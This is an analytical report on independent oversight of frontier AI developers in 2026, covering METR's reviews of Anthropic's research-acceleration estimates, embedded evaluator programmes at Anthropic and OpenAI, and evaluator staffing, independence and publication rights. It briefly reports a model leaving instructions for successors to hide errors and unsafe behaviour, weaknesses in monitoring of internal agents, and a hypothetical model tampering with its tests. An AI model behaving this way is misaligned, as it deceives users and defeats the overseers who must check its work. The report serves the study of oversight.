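On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covers a newer risk report, which Anthropic published on 14 August about the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

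Much depended on whether AI had doubled the speed of research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR also had the private version of Anthropic's report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

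The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in these numbers. A reader of the public version would have concluded that the company was still below the threshold, when the private version indicated that nobody could tell. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had not published a false figure. But an early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before anyone is sure, so it was more important to report that the result was too close to call.

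METR's view reached the public 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic's managers had the private estimate by August and could have acted on it then, so the delay mainly affected outsiders such as legislators and other developers. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the joint review. According to Mowshowitz, she read the acceleration study and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

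Anthropic did not dispute the main result. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also said that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

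### What did the deeper access add?

In May, METR could show that Anthropic's argument was weak, but it had no estimate of its own. By November it had one, with a range of uncertainty and a view about the causes. METR had also resolved part of its earlier objection by measuring the partial speed-up that it had accused Anthropic of overlooking in February.

Access doesn't account for the whole difference, because the models had also changed. The May review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, while the later study covered the period in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. AI may have been speeding up research much more by then, in which case even a shallow review in October would have found more than a shallow review in May. For the later study, METR also had more staff time and help from Anthropic's own specialists.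 It asked how much faster research was going, whereas in May it had asked whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Outsiders could already estimate part of the November result. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa drew on Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). He gave this as his personal opinion, which others at METR did not share. His figure is also for a different quantity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for experiments to finish, so the company's models need not improve twice as fast.

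Anthropic's published figures supported the same conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, its documentation for a recent Claude Haiku model gave an acceleration of about 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Although the internal models changed the estimate only a little, their scores made that explanation much harder to defend.

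A better test of access holds the date and subject fixed, and comparing the two versions of the August report comes close to this. METR could compare what Anthropic said publicly and privately about 15 July, so neither better models nor a different question can explain the gap. In principle, METR could have found the gap without spending eleven weeks at the company, because the essential evidence was a document. An overseer with little money should probably ask for the unredacted report first.

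The longer stay was more useful for explaining the speed-up. An overseer relying on a report written after the interpretation was settled could not have ruled out faster growth in training compute or discovered how uncertain the bottlenecks were. But the study also shows how an evaluator can come to depend on its hosts. The people at Anthropic who knew the data best helped METR analyse it, and they may have prevented serious mistakes while also passing on their own assumptions.

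### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, while METR's team was working on the acceleration study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic pledged to give employee-level access to independent evaluators working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for OpenAI that day. McCandlish has said the acceleration study began well before this pledge and is separate from it.

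Anthropic announced its three tiers of access on 15 October. METR's six-person team is in the top tier and has employee-level access, except to a few categories of information.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's systems and found weaknesses in its monitoring of internal AI agents. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a broader programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with agreements with four organisations, each covering its own subject.

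Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. OpenAI has reason to investigate this because, according to UA.News, it had published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will receive training records, flagged behaviour and selected models, some of them unreleased. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it would make the company look bad.

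Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will review the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after post-training. Its staff will work on site for six weeks to find out how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If a test misses most deception, a good score on it is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, so the review could change how much weight outsiders give to several other safety claims.

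METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, both focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will send researchers who specialise in interpreting models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it finds. Goodfire's role is therefore closer to a consultant's than an inspector's. It may well prevent problems, but outsiders should rely on it less than on the other three firms as an independent check.

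If both evaluators started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end on 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027, so neither could be expected to have final results by early December. Apollo did not say when it would begin.

| Work | When | Access | Main limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | Anthropic chose the claim and most of the evidence | METR warned that a developer could game such a review |
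| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | March 2026 | Unredacted report, other non-public evidence | As above | METR reviewed the report and a revised version |
| METR's review on automated research | May 2026 | Report and some non-public material | Relied largely on Anthropic's summaries | Low risk accepted, evidence inadequate |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Internal models and chains of thought at four companies | One month | Six findings; monitors very hard for models of the time to defeat |
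| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Internal monitoring | Three weeks | Weaknesses in monitoring |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews, 2.5 full-time staff | Some sensitive data; no check of the compute split | Progress about twice as fast; July threshold plausibly crossed |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Announced 15 October 2026 | Six people with employee-level access | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Under way |
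| OpenAI's four assessors | Announced 16 November 2026 | Selected models, code, data and staff | Agreed subjects, approved staff, no Slack | First results still to come |

### What counts as employee-level access?

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

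Mowshowitz similarly says that the pilot programme does not meet Altman's commitment, though he thinks the four organisations are good choices and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. He worries that the company is quietly retreating to the weaker of its two commitments, but hopes that the pilot will lead to something better.

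OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and they can use a procedure to get a statement from OpenAI about something they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

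Some of this is reasonable. "Employee-level" is vague, because employees at a frontier developer do not see everything either. An engineer who works on the payment system probably can't open the weights of the next model. METR's own standard is more useful: an outsider should have about the same access as an employee who studies similar questions. By that standard, OpenAI's agreements do fairly well on access to checkpoints, source code and training data, but badly on access to staff and their discussions. An OpenAI researcher who was worried about a training run could message anyone who had worked on it and search old discussions to see whether somebody else had noticed the same thing.

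The approved list matters more when fewer people know about a problem. If five people out of 1,000 know about a fault, and the evaluators may speak to 50 chosen at random, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of the 50 knows about it. A well-chosen list would do better, since the people who run a system are the most likely to know its faults. But OpenAI makes the final choice, and neither OpenAI nor the evaluators can choose well when the fault is somewhere they don't suspect.

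Employees who are not on the list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so they can't raise a concern in confidence. Few are likely to try after the dismissals that autumn, which two of the former employees attribute to their contact with outside evaluators.

These restrictions will hurt some of the assessments much more than others. Transluce can learn most of what it needs about a set of tests by running them and reading the results. Apollo has to judge whether any model attempted subversion during internal use, and the first sign of that could easily be a message from a puzzled engineer to a colleague. Without access to Slack, Apollo would learn of the event only if somebody had also recorded it in a system Apollo is allowed to search.

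Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the pledge, because METR's team can talk to staff fairly freely. But METR is the only organisation in the top tier, so if it overlooks something, there may be nobody else with enough access to notice. OpenAI's four groups are less likely to all miss the same thing, although each of them sees less. Narrow access can also produce important results, as it did in METR's acceleration study, which used a predefined list of interview topics. The study had one well-defined quantity to measure, and Anthropic had already collected most of the data. An evaluator looking for misbehaviour that nobody has recorded lacks those advantages and needs to be able to follow up on a chance remark.

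## How many people does oversight take, and who should employ them?

METR had around 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Anthropic and OpenAI each employ thousands of people. Six of METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI. In May 2026 Apollo had three people in its new San Francisco office and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*.

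Government bodies are somewhat larger. The EU's AI Office has about 140 staff, according to Agence Europe, but they also handle policy and other work, so fewer of them can examine models. The UK AI Security Institute says it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. The US Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

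Tom's Guide cites an estimate from the documentary *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 work specifically on AI safety. The safety figure looks too low, since METR and the UK institute alone would account for well over half of it. Still, far fewer people work on safety than on building AGI, and this limits how much any oversight body can examine.

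### What 28 weeks of work can cover

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. In the same period, a company of 4,000 people would do 44,000 person-weeks of work, about 1,600 times as much.

The table shows one way to spend the 1,100 hours. The 15 interviews match METR's approximate number, but the other quantities are illustrative.

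| Task | Hours | What the hours buy |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, with preparation and notes | 75 | 15 people, or one employee in 267 |
| Close reading of agents' transcripts | 250 | 500 transcripts at half an hour each |
| Reanalysis of the company's data | 300 | A thorough check of one central estimate |
| New experiments | 300 | A few small ones |
| Writing, checking and discussing redactions | 175 | One report |

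This is enough to answer one well-defined question if the company has already collected the data, as Anthropic had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. A team that had to test all of those models itself would have needed more time.

The same team could not watch the whole company. If Anthropic's monitoring software flagged 50 events each working day, and each took an hour to investigate, the flagged events alone would take 2,750 hours over the 11 weeks, leaving the team no time to look for events the software missed.

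A small team is much better at finding a bad practice that is common across a company than a single dangerous experiment, unless somebody tells it where to look. Suppose evaluators examine a random 2% of a company's projects. They have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one instance of a fault that affects 100 projects, but only a 2% chance of seeing a fault that affects one.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has more time. Six people working 44 weeks a year provide 264 person-weeks, nearly ten times what the acceleration study had. If Anthropic kept releasing a model every 21 days, as it did in September, the team could spend about 15 person-weeks on each release, with no time left for other work.

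Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and he contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He is right about a full audit, but six people can still answer a series of narrower questions. Krell also wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable. Increasing it with the amount of work agents do inside the company might be better, since the evaluators have to check that work.

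Small teams need to choose their questions carefully. According to AISI's summary of its advice, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise first work out which decision a test could affect. For example, a test that could delay next week's internal deployment should usually come before a test of a model the company has already withdrawn.

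Some useful oversight takes very few people. One experienced evaluator can comment on a draft safety policy in a few days, or sit in on the meetings where managers decide whether to continue a training run. In those cases, the company's willingness to give an evaluator access matters more than the size of the oversight body's staff.

### Skills that are hard to find

Investigating a model that has learned to tamper with its tests would take several kinds of specialist. A machine learning researcher would have to recognise that the grader rewarded the tampering. Someone with experience in computer forensics would reconstruct the model's actions from logs, some of which might be missing or misleading. A good interviewer would find out whether engineers had noticed the problem and what they had done about it. If the model was used for biology, a biologist would have to judge whether the faulty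 results were dangerous or merely wrong.

Hardly anyone has all the skills oversight requires, and a team of two or three will lack some of them. The team can rely on the developer for those, as METR did at Anthropic, but this makes it somewhat less independent.

An evaluator also needs security staff who may never evaluate a model. According to METR, the attackers who targeted it in May 2026 used AI agents to automate their search for weaknesses. METR has to spread the cost of defending against such attacks over a few dozen employees, while a large company can spread it over thousands.

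Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider that her problem was a shortage of talent rather than money. METR's job postings offered up to $503,000 a year, and Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. If a specialist costs $700,000 a year, including overheads but not computing power, that sum would pay METR's 35 staff for nearly three years or 100 people for one year, though METR would struggle to find the other 65 people.

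The main reason is that frontier developers are the best places to learn how frontier training works, and they want to keep the people who know. They can also offer shares that may become extremely valuable, but an evaluator that wants to stay independent can't pay its staff in shares of the companies it assesses.

Governments find it even harder to compete for staff. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, about two-fifths of METR's top advertised salary. The voluntary federal reviews use classified tests of cyber capability, so some of the people involved need security clearances, which take time and exclude many foreign researchers. EU institutions normally hire EU citizens, although many of the specialists they want come from elsewhere. Apollo Research, by contrast, offers to sponsor visas.

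Non-profits have made some progress in hiring. METR wrote in its June progress report that it had recruited researchers from top PhD programmes and given some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time jobs. It also hired an experienced chief operating officer. New PhDs can bring strong research skills, but most will not have seen how a large training run goes wrong, so they need time with people who have.

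The number of employees can also overstate how much oversight an organisation can do. In May Apollo said that evaluations had become its second priority, behind research into whether and how future models will scheme. It was also hiring people to build a monitoring product. The research on scheming may eventually make evaluations much better, but the scientists doing it have less time to read developers' logs.

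Public bodies can get around some of these limits by paying for outside advice or arranging staff loans. METR says the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing loss of control risks. This gives the office expertise it might not be able to hire, but its own staff still have to know enough to question the advice. A secondment, in which an employee works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns, could help with that. If the AI Office sent two engineers to work with an embedded team for six months, they would come back knowing what a developer's records look like. Engineers on loan from a developer would know even more on their first day, but they would be examining the industry they expect to return to.

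### Minimum conditions for independence

An evaluator who stands to lose money from an unfavourable finding may do a worse job even if they are honest. A strange transcript often has several explanations, and the evaluator may settle too quickly on the harmless one. Independence therefore affects how likely staff are to recognise a problem as well as how likely they are to report it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. It can help small evaluators refuse poor terms, because they can cite a common rule instead of making their own demands.

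AEF-1's guideline of 20 business days for testing is longer than the gap of about 15 business days between Anthropic's two September releases. A team that tested each model for 20 business days before starting the next would fall behind a single developer releasing at that pace. A second team could solve this if the evaluator could recruit enough people.

More than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out further conditions in an open letter on 18 September 2026. They called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, this means at a minimum that

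- frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator,
- the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and
- no payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

The letter does not forbid a developer from paying for an evaluation. A fixed fee would meet all three conditions, even if the evaluator hoped for another contract the following year. This leaves a considerable gap, because an evaluator can want to please a client even when nothing in writing ties the fee to the findings. The second condition closes part of that gap, since an evaluator that does no other business with the developer has less to lose.

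### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

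Accenture already had a large business relationship with Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2025), the companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies use Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

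This conflicts with the letter's second condition. The arrangement appears to meet the other two, since nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic owns Accenture or that the payments depend on the findings.

Accenture's fee is probably a smaller conflict of interest than its existing business of recommending Claude to clients. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, although the managers responsible for this contract might depend on Anthropic. But a report that Claude deceives its users would embarrass the consultants who recommend it.

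There are good arguments for choosing Accenture anyway. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which many research non-profits lack. Accenture also has a reputation to protect with clients who have no connection to Anthropic. The money could expand the field too. The two companies plan to invest a combined $400 million a year or more, and at $700,000 per specialist, $400 million would pay for about 570 people, or 16 times METR's staff. But they have not said how much they will spend on evaluators, and Accenture will recruit from the same small pool as METR.

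Anthropic says it is funding Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture will also work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That reduces Accenture's dependence on Anthropic but may create the same conflict of interest with them. Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

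In criteria published in October, Anthropic said evaluators need expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet these criteria and still have a large commercial interest in the company's success. Anthropic could reduce this problem by limiting Accenture's work to technical support and relying on others for conclusions it presents to the public as independent.

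### Free tokens, old colleagues and the right to refuse

METR comes much closer to meeting the letter's conditions. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it also does not accept payment for its assessments, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. These tokens have a cash value because developers charge for the use of their models by the token.

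Whether free tokens compromise an evaluator depends on how it uses them. Tokens for testing the developer's own model are like a car that a manufacturer lends to a crash-test laboratory, which has little other use for the car. METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Without them, it would have to pay the market price or do less of this work, so these tokens are closer to income. The amounts can be large, as the theft of METR's credits in March showed.

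A developer could stop supplying tokens after a critical report without breaking any promise. METR could guard against this by asking for a fixed amount of tokens in advance that the company can't reduce, or by paying for the tokens it uses in general research. The second option would use some of its donations, but METR appears to have money to spare and few people to spend it on.

Critics have also questioned METR's personal connections. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule on donations covers direct payments from companies and their employees, but not friendships or shared views. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR in 2022. Similar connections exist throughout the field because few people have the necessary experience.

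Former employees can be among the best evaluators of the company they left, because they know which teams keep poor records and which questions managers prefer to avoid. The clearest reason to exclude one is that they still have a financial interest in the company. A former employee who holds $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by publishing a critical report that lowered the share price by 5%. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes this conflict more important. Evaluators can remove the conflict by selling their shares. If they can't sell yet, a colleague should do the assessment.

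OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. A purchase would have broken the letter's first condition. None of the conditions covers an evaluator that is hoping for an offer, although its owners could gain far more from a sale than from any fee. Goodfire's refusal is a good sign, but evaluators should at least have to disclose acquisition talks.

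Developers will also want some say over who enters their offices. They have a legitimate interest in keeping out anyone who poses a security risk or is about to join a competitor. But an unlimited right of approval would let a company turn away its best-informed critics. For example, if an evaluator hired one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, OpenAI could refuse to admit them. A fairer rule would allow refusals only on listed grounds, require written reasons, and let the evaluator publish the number of people refused, so that it could alert outsiders to a pattern without naming anyone.

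### Cooling-off periods and exclusive clients

During a cooling-off period, someone who has changed jobs may not do certain work. The period can apply when someone moves from a developer to an overseer or vice versa. Its purpose and drawbacks differ between the two cases.

The first keeps people from judging their own recent work or their close colleagues. The number of evaluators it excludes depends mostly on how broadly it applies. Suppose 200 people in the world have the skills to be embedded evaluators, and 120 of them left one of four developers in the past two years, 30 from each. A rule that bars all 120 from assessing any developer leaves 80 people, while one that bars them only from assessing their former employer leaves 170 for each company. The narrower rule removes most of the direct conflict of interest and excludes far fewer people, but it doesn't address sympathy for the industry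 in general.

The second rule keeps an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. A job offer can reward a favourable report later, even without a written agreement. Other industries have similar rules. A senior US bank examiner generally has to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined, and an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if someone who worked on that company's audit for the firm became the company's finance chief within the past year.

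A one-year ban on joining the assessed developer would deter some applicants, because AI researchers have few comparable employers and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. The oversight body could pay former staff during the ban. If staff typically stay for three years, a fourth year on full pay would raise salary costs by a third. That is probably affordable for a well-funded body, and fairer than making staff bear the cost. A shorter ban would deter fewer applicants, but a developer could more easily hold a job open until it ended.

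Banning evaluators from serving two developers at once would protect the developers' secrets and stop an evaluator from favouring one client over its rival. But it would also have prevented METR's report on four companies, which was able to compare their safeguards. It would also make an evaluator more dependent on its only client, because if that company withdrew access, the evaluator would have no frontier developer left to study.

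The ban makes more sense for individuals than for organisations. An employee could work inside one developer at a time and wait some months before moving to another, while the organisation continued to serve several. Even then, teams of six at four developers would take 24 of METR's 35 or so staff, and some of the rest would have to manage the organisation and protect its computers. Nuclear and banking regulators also rotate inspectors regularly to stop them from becoming too close to their hosts, and doing the same here would need still more people.

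### Choosing an employer

| Employer | Main strength | Main weakness | Who can put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Can combine evaluation with legal powers | Low pay and slow hiring | Ministers and legislators |
| Donor-funded non-profit | Specialist staff and no fee from the developer | Small, with uncertain income | Donors, and developers that control access |
| Commercial firm | Can raise money and grow quickly | Other business with the same companies | Clients |
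| Levy-funded body | Steady income that no single company controls | Needs a law or an industry agreement | Whoever governs the fund |

Governments are the natural employers of people who use legal powers, since a private evaluator should not be able to order a company to withdraw a product. Public employees also don't need to win contracts from developers. But their priorities can change after an election, and a government that wants to lead in AI may not welcome bad news about its largest AI companies.

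Non-profits currently have some of the strongest specialists and the fewest commercial conflicts, but they depend on donors, who can change their minds. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support independent assessment at the scale required. METR's recent commitments suggest that the best-known evaluators can raise plenty of money for now, but a newcomer may find it much harder. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

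Commercial firms can hire at market rates and build large teams, and the work could attract new firms with no other business in AI. But developers would usually choose the firm, and they would prefer one that was pleasant to deal with. In other industries, changing who pays and selects the auditor has changed what auditors report.

A levy would make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluators. Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, would bring together the founding members and supply the first capital. This could start without a new law. But if the association also chose the evaluators, the companies would still be hiring their own inspectors as a group, so the fund would need a board on which developers did not have a majority.

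The sums are small for the industry. A levy of 0.1% on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, enough for about 140 specialists at $700,000 each. To protect the evaluators, the rate should stay fixed for several years regardless of what they find. If the levy were compulsory, companies that refused to let evaluators in would still have to pay it, so refusing would not save them money.

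A levy determines where the money comes from, but the people doing the oversight could still work for different employers. A public body could choose an evaluator for each developer from among non-profits and firms without conflicting business, and pay it from the fund. The public body would need enough technical staff to judge the quality of the assessments, but far fewer than if it did all the work itself. Developers could begin before any law required it, by committing money for five years to a fund they do not control. Anthropic has said it favours pooled funding in the long term, and its share of the Accenture programme is far larger than such a fund would need to start.

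## Who controls what overseers publish, and who acts on it?

An evaluator with secure funding and a skilled team may still be unable to tell anyone except the developer about a serious problem it finds. Sometimes that is enough, because the developer can fix the problem alone. But other people often need to act as well, as the Australian government did over the Medicare portal. If a faulty grader has taught one company's model to tamper with its tests, only the other developers can check their own graders for the same fault. For them, the detection lag continues while only the evaluator and the first developer know about the problem.

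Secrecy also leaves the developer to judge its own response to an overseer's findings. METR and Redwood Research finished testing OpenAI's internal monitoring on 11 August 2026 and published their findings 72 days later. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

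Keeping such details private at first makes sense because an attacker could use them. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A similar deadline would work for evaluators, as long as they withheld anything that would still be dangerous after the repair.

### Four rights

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of serious misbehaviour. If the evaluator has the right to reach its own conclusions, it can put that figure in its report even if the company disagrees. If it can also publish without approval, the public can learn the figure. Readers can check the figure only if the evaluator can also show its evidence, such as how many cases it tested. And if the company removes some of that evidence, readers won't know unless the evaluator can say what it had to withhold.

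Letting evaluators say that something was withheld does the developer little harm and can help readers a good deal. Suppose 20% of evaluations find something serious, and developers remove the serious part from half of those reports. If evaluators can't mention redactions, each report that looks clean has an 11% chance (10/90) of omitting a serious finding. Now suppose evaluators always disclose redactions, and 30% of the reports on harmless systems also have some, to protect ordinary trade secrets. A report that looks clean and has no redactions then omits nothing serious, while one with redactions has a 29% chance (10/34) of omitting a serious finding. The numbers are illustrative, but readers would know which reports to ask about without developers having to reveal any secrets.

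Such a disclosure can take one sentence. In its report on four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

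Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

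These replies and the anonymous accounts may both be true. A company that decides what counts as confidential can have a lot of editorial control over a report without approving its text. For example, how a company trained a model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaves.

OpenAI had also not always followed the practice it described. In the review of its monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. In June, METR (2026) had opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. That is a poor condition for an independent evaluation, though METR was at least able to disclose it.

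### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Evaluators in its first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, according to Reuters. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

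Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that redactions of METR's work must fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. This safeguard is important because a company that could add categories after reading a report could remove whatever it disliked.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons. Some control over what SecureBio publishes is easy to defend, since a careless report on biological risks could itself be dangerous. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in a report that Anthropic has to approve. A specialist outside both organisations could instead check the text for dangerous details without changing the criticism.

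Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI, one on what training encourages models to do and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

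Apollo has less freedom with what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs no longer existed, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

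The rule keeps mistaken gossip out of a published report, which is fair to the company. But it works badly for facts that staff know but nobody wrote down, which are the main reason to interview staff. Asking for an attestation could also expose the source if only three people knew about the monitor. Apollo could reduce that risk by asking about several weeks at once.

Both companies say they leave conclusions to the evaluators, except for Anthropic's approval right over newcomers. The table compares the other three rights.

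| Arrangement in 2026 | Publish without approval? | Show the evidence? | Say what was withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Subject to OpenAI's approval | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only, with redactions | Full report to OpenAI only | No |
| Anthropic's first tier | No | Subject to approval | Not stated |
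| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Yes | Subject to redactions | Yes, and can challenge redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redactions on request | OpenAI may ask to remove it | Yes, with the effect on conclusions |

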